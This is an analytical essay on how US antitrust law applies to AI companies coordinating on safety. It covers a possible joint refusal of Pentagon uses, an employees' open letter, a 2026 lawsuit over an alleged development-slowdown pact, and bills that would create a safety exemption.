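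The lawyers had relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which Black residents of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of that boycott, and reversed a judgment that made the boycotters pay for the merchants' lost business. The justices said the lawyers' case was different because the Mississippi boycotters wanted equal treatment and no special economic advantage, while the lawyers wanted more money for themselves.

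AI companies that jointly refused the Pentagon would, like the lawyers, be competing sellers withholding a service from a government customer. Like the residents of Claiborne County, they would have a political goal and would not be asking for more money. But a court would probably put them closer to the lawyers, because the agreement would also give them a commercial advantage by protecting each company from losing contracts to the others.

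A safety argument would not help companies much in defending an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing price with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public in that industry, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could likewise lose an antitrust case even if they truthfully argued that competition for military contracts makes them drop safeguards.

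It is uncertain whether a court would treat the companies' agreement as illegal per se, because it would not be about price. *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) may be a better guide. A group of dentists had agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to make bad treatment decisions. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but still condemned the agreement without a detailed study of the market. It also rejected the idea that sellers may jointly withhold something because customers will use it unwisely. An agreement to keep AI models from the Pentagon for certain uses would rest on much the same idea.

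Companies have more freedom to set safety standards together, since a good standard can help buyers identify products that work, but they cannot rig the process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and won 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that *Noerr* did not protect them, even though many state and local governments routinely turned the code into law.

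### The employees' open letter

In the last week of February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together to continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", which could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. They hoped the letter would create "shared understanding".

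Their reasoning is sound as strategy. A company might give up a contract if that kept the Pentagon from getting a surveillance tool, but not if a competitor would supply the tool the next day. It would therefore need to know the competitor's plans, but antitrust law tries to keep competitors unsure of one another so that each makes its own decision.

The employees almost certainly broke no law by signing. They were expressing an opinion, and most of them had no power to decide what their companies sold. The executives could have faced legal risk, depending on how they responded.

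| Response | Probable judgment | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The companies file a joint brief for Anthropic | Lawful, whatever their motives | A side deal on contract terms |
| Each company refuses on its own | Lawful, even if all of them refuse | Evidence that they exchanged promises |
| The companies agree to refuse | Probably unlawful | A court might extend *Claiborne Hardware* or find little harm to competition |

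A company that turns away a customer on its own has strong legal protection. The Supreme Court has recognized since 1919 that a business may generally choose its customers, and it held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough by itself to support a claim of conspiracy. OpenAI therefore took fairly little legal risk in February when it said it shared Anthropic's limits, because it was describing its own policy. Saying it would refuse as long as Google did would have been much riskier.

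Courts can infer an agreement without a direct promise, though. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict cheap showings of their films. Each could see that the others had received it. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that joining a plan they knew required joint action was enough to show an agreement. If Google and OpenAI had both refused the Pentagon in March, a plaintiff could have compared the employees' letter to the theater chain's. The comparison would have been weak because the chain was a powerful customer making a specific proposal, while the employees were asking their own bosses to take a stand.

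A plaintiff would also look for behavior that made sense only if the other companies joined in, such as giving up a large contract that a competitor could take. When several companies do this, it can look like evidence of conspiracy, even though the same sacrifice by one company would suggest principle. The best defense would be documents showing that each company decided for its own reasons, ideally before it knew what the others had decided.

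If the companies agreed to refuse, the government would be both the customer and the prosecutor. In this dispute, such an agreement would have given an administration already angry with Anthropic a reason to sue its competitors as well. The companies could lawfully have pursued the same goal by jointly asking Congress to ban these uses of AI. A ban would also have solved the problem described in the letter, because it would have bound every supplier.

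### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The antitrust risk became concrete in September 2026. In a September 12 essay, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development together. He wrote that the government should mediate "or at least enable" the discussions, and would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed agreement that day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman also said that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

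On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their chatbots more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue instead that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" by the companies' leaders. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't have to.

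The plaintiffs' weakest point is proving that the companies made an agreement. Executives who say that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily promised to do it, and Lehane's several weeks of work could have concerned testing or security. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for an exemption, but they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky. A judge might allow that argument, because in *Pennington* the Supreme Court let trial judges admit evidence of lawful lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct, as long as it is relevant and not unfairly prejudicial.

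### Proposals to permit cooperation on safety

Supporters of an exemption argue that the law deters useful cooperation even when that cooperation is legal. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill that they think would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security risks. A Lawfare article adds that competition already rewards AI companies for cutting corners on safety. A later Lawfare article by the same author argues that a coordinated pause in development may be both the most valuable safety measure available and the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

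There is little direct evidence that antitrust fears discourage AI companies from working together on safety. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing the first Lawfare article, mentions this limit as a possible example of antitrust fears affecting cooperation. But a company has other reasons not to show a competitor an unreleased model. Lehane's account also shows that the companies could work together for weeks without an exemption. Still, the subscribers sued within days of his confirmation, so companies had some reason to fear antitrust claims.

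Opponents reply that cartels have often claimed to be protecting the public. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. His personal opinion was that the combination would shield established companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh similarly wants regulators to make sure that Project Glasswing, a group of organizations Anthropic selected to fix software flaws with its Mythos model, does not become a front for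 a cartel.

Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department. One warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", which fairly describes *Allied Tube*. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may stop the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

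Companies currently have little general guidance. The agencies rescinded their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The investment firm a16z (2026) complained to the agencies about the withdrawal. A company can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A 1984 law also lets companies avoid triple damages if they register a joint research project. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that these options allow more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

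Neither guidance nor informal government approval binds private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along. Technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House on September 29 (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), but their signatures would not protect an otherwise illegal agreement.

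Only Congress can give reliable protection against private suits. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, or agree to delay or limit AI systems to reduce those risks. Agreements to delay or limit systems would require advance written notice to the Justice Department, but not its approval.

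The bill has some safeguards against cartels. A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purposes were an insubstantial part of what it did. The attorney general could also seek to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase the overall risk. However, the notices would be secret, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold back a product. The bill's explicit ban on boycotts and price fixing also applies only to the information-sharing part, where companies are less likely to need it.

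Google and the trade association SIIA endorsed the bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Schiff and Banks also filed the proposal as an amendment to the 2027 defense bill. The Congressional Record lists the amendment as lying on the table, meaning the Senate had received it but not taken it up.

Even if Congress had passed this bill before February 2026, it probably would not have protected the joint refusal the employees wanted. The bill covers limits on the "use" of AI, but only to reduce listed risks, such as theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over an AI system. Domestic surveillance is not on the list. A company might argue that autonomous weapons involve a loss of control, but the Pentagon could answer that choosing to let a machine fire is different from losing control of it.

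A House version would have been even less useful in a dispute with the administration, because the administration could have taken away the companies' exemption. Under the text published by the House Rules Committee, companies would have lost it if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were not acting in good faith.
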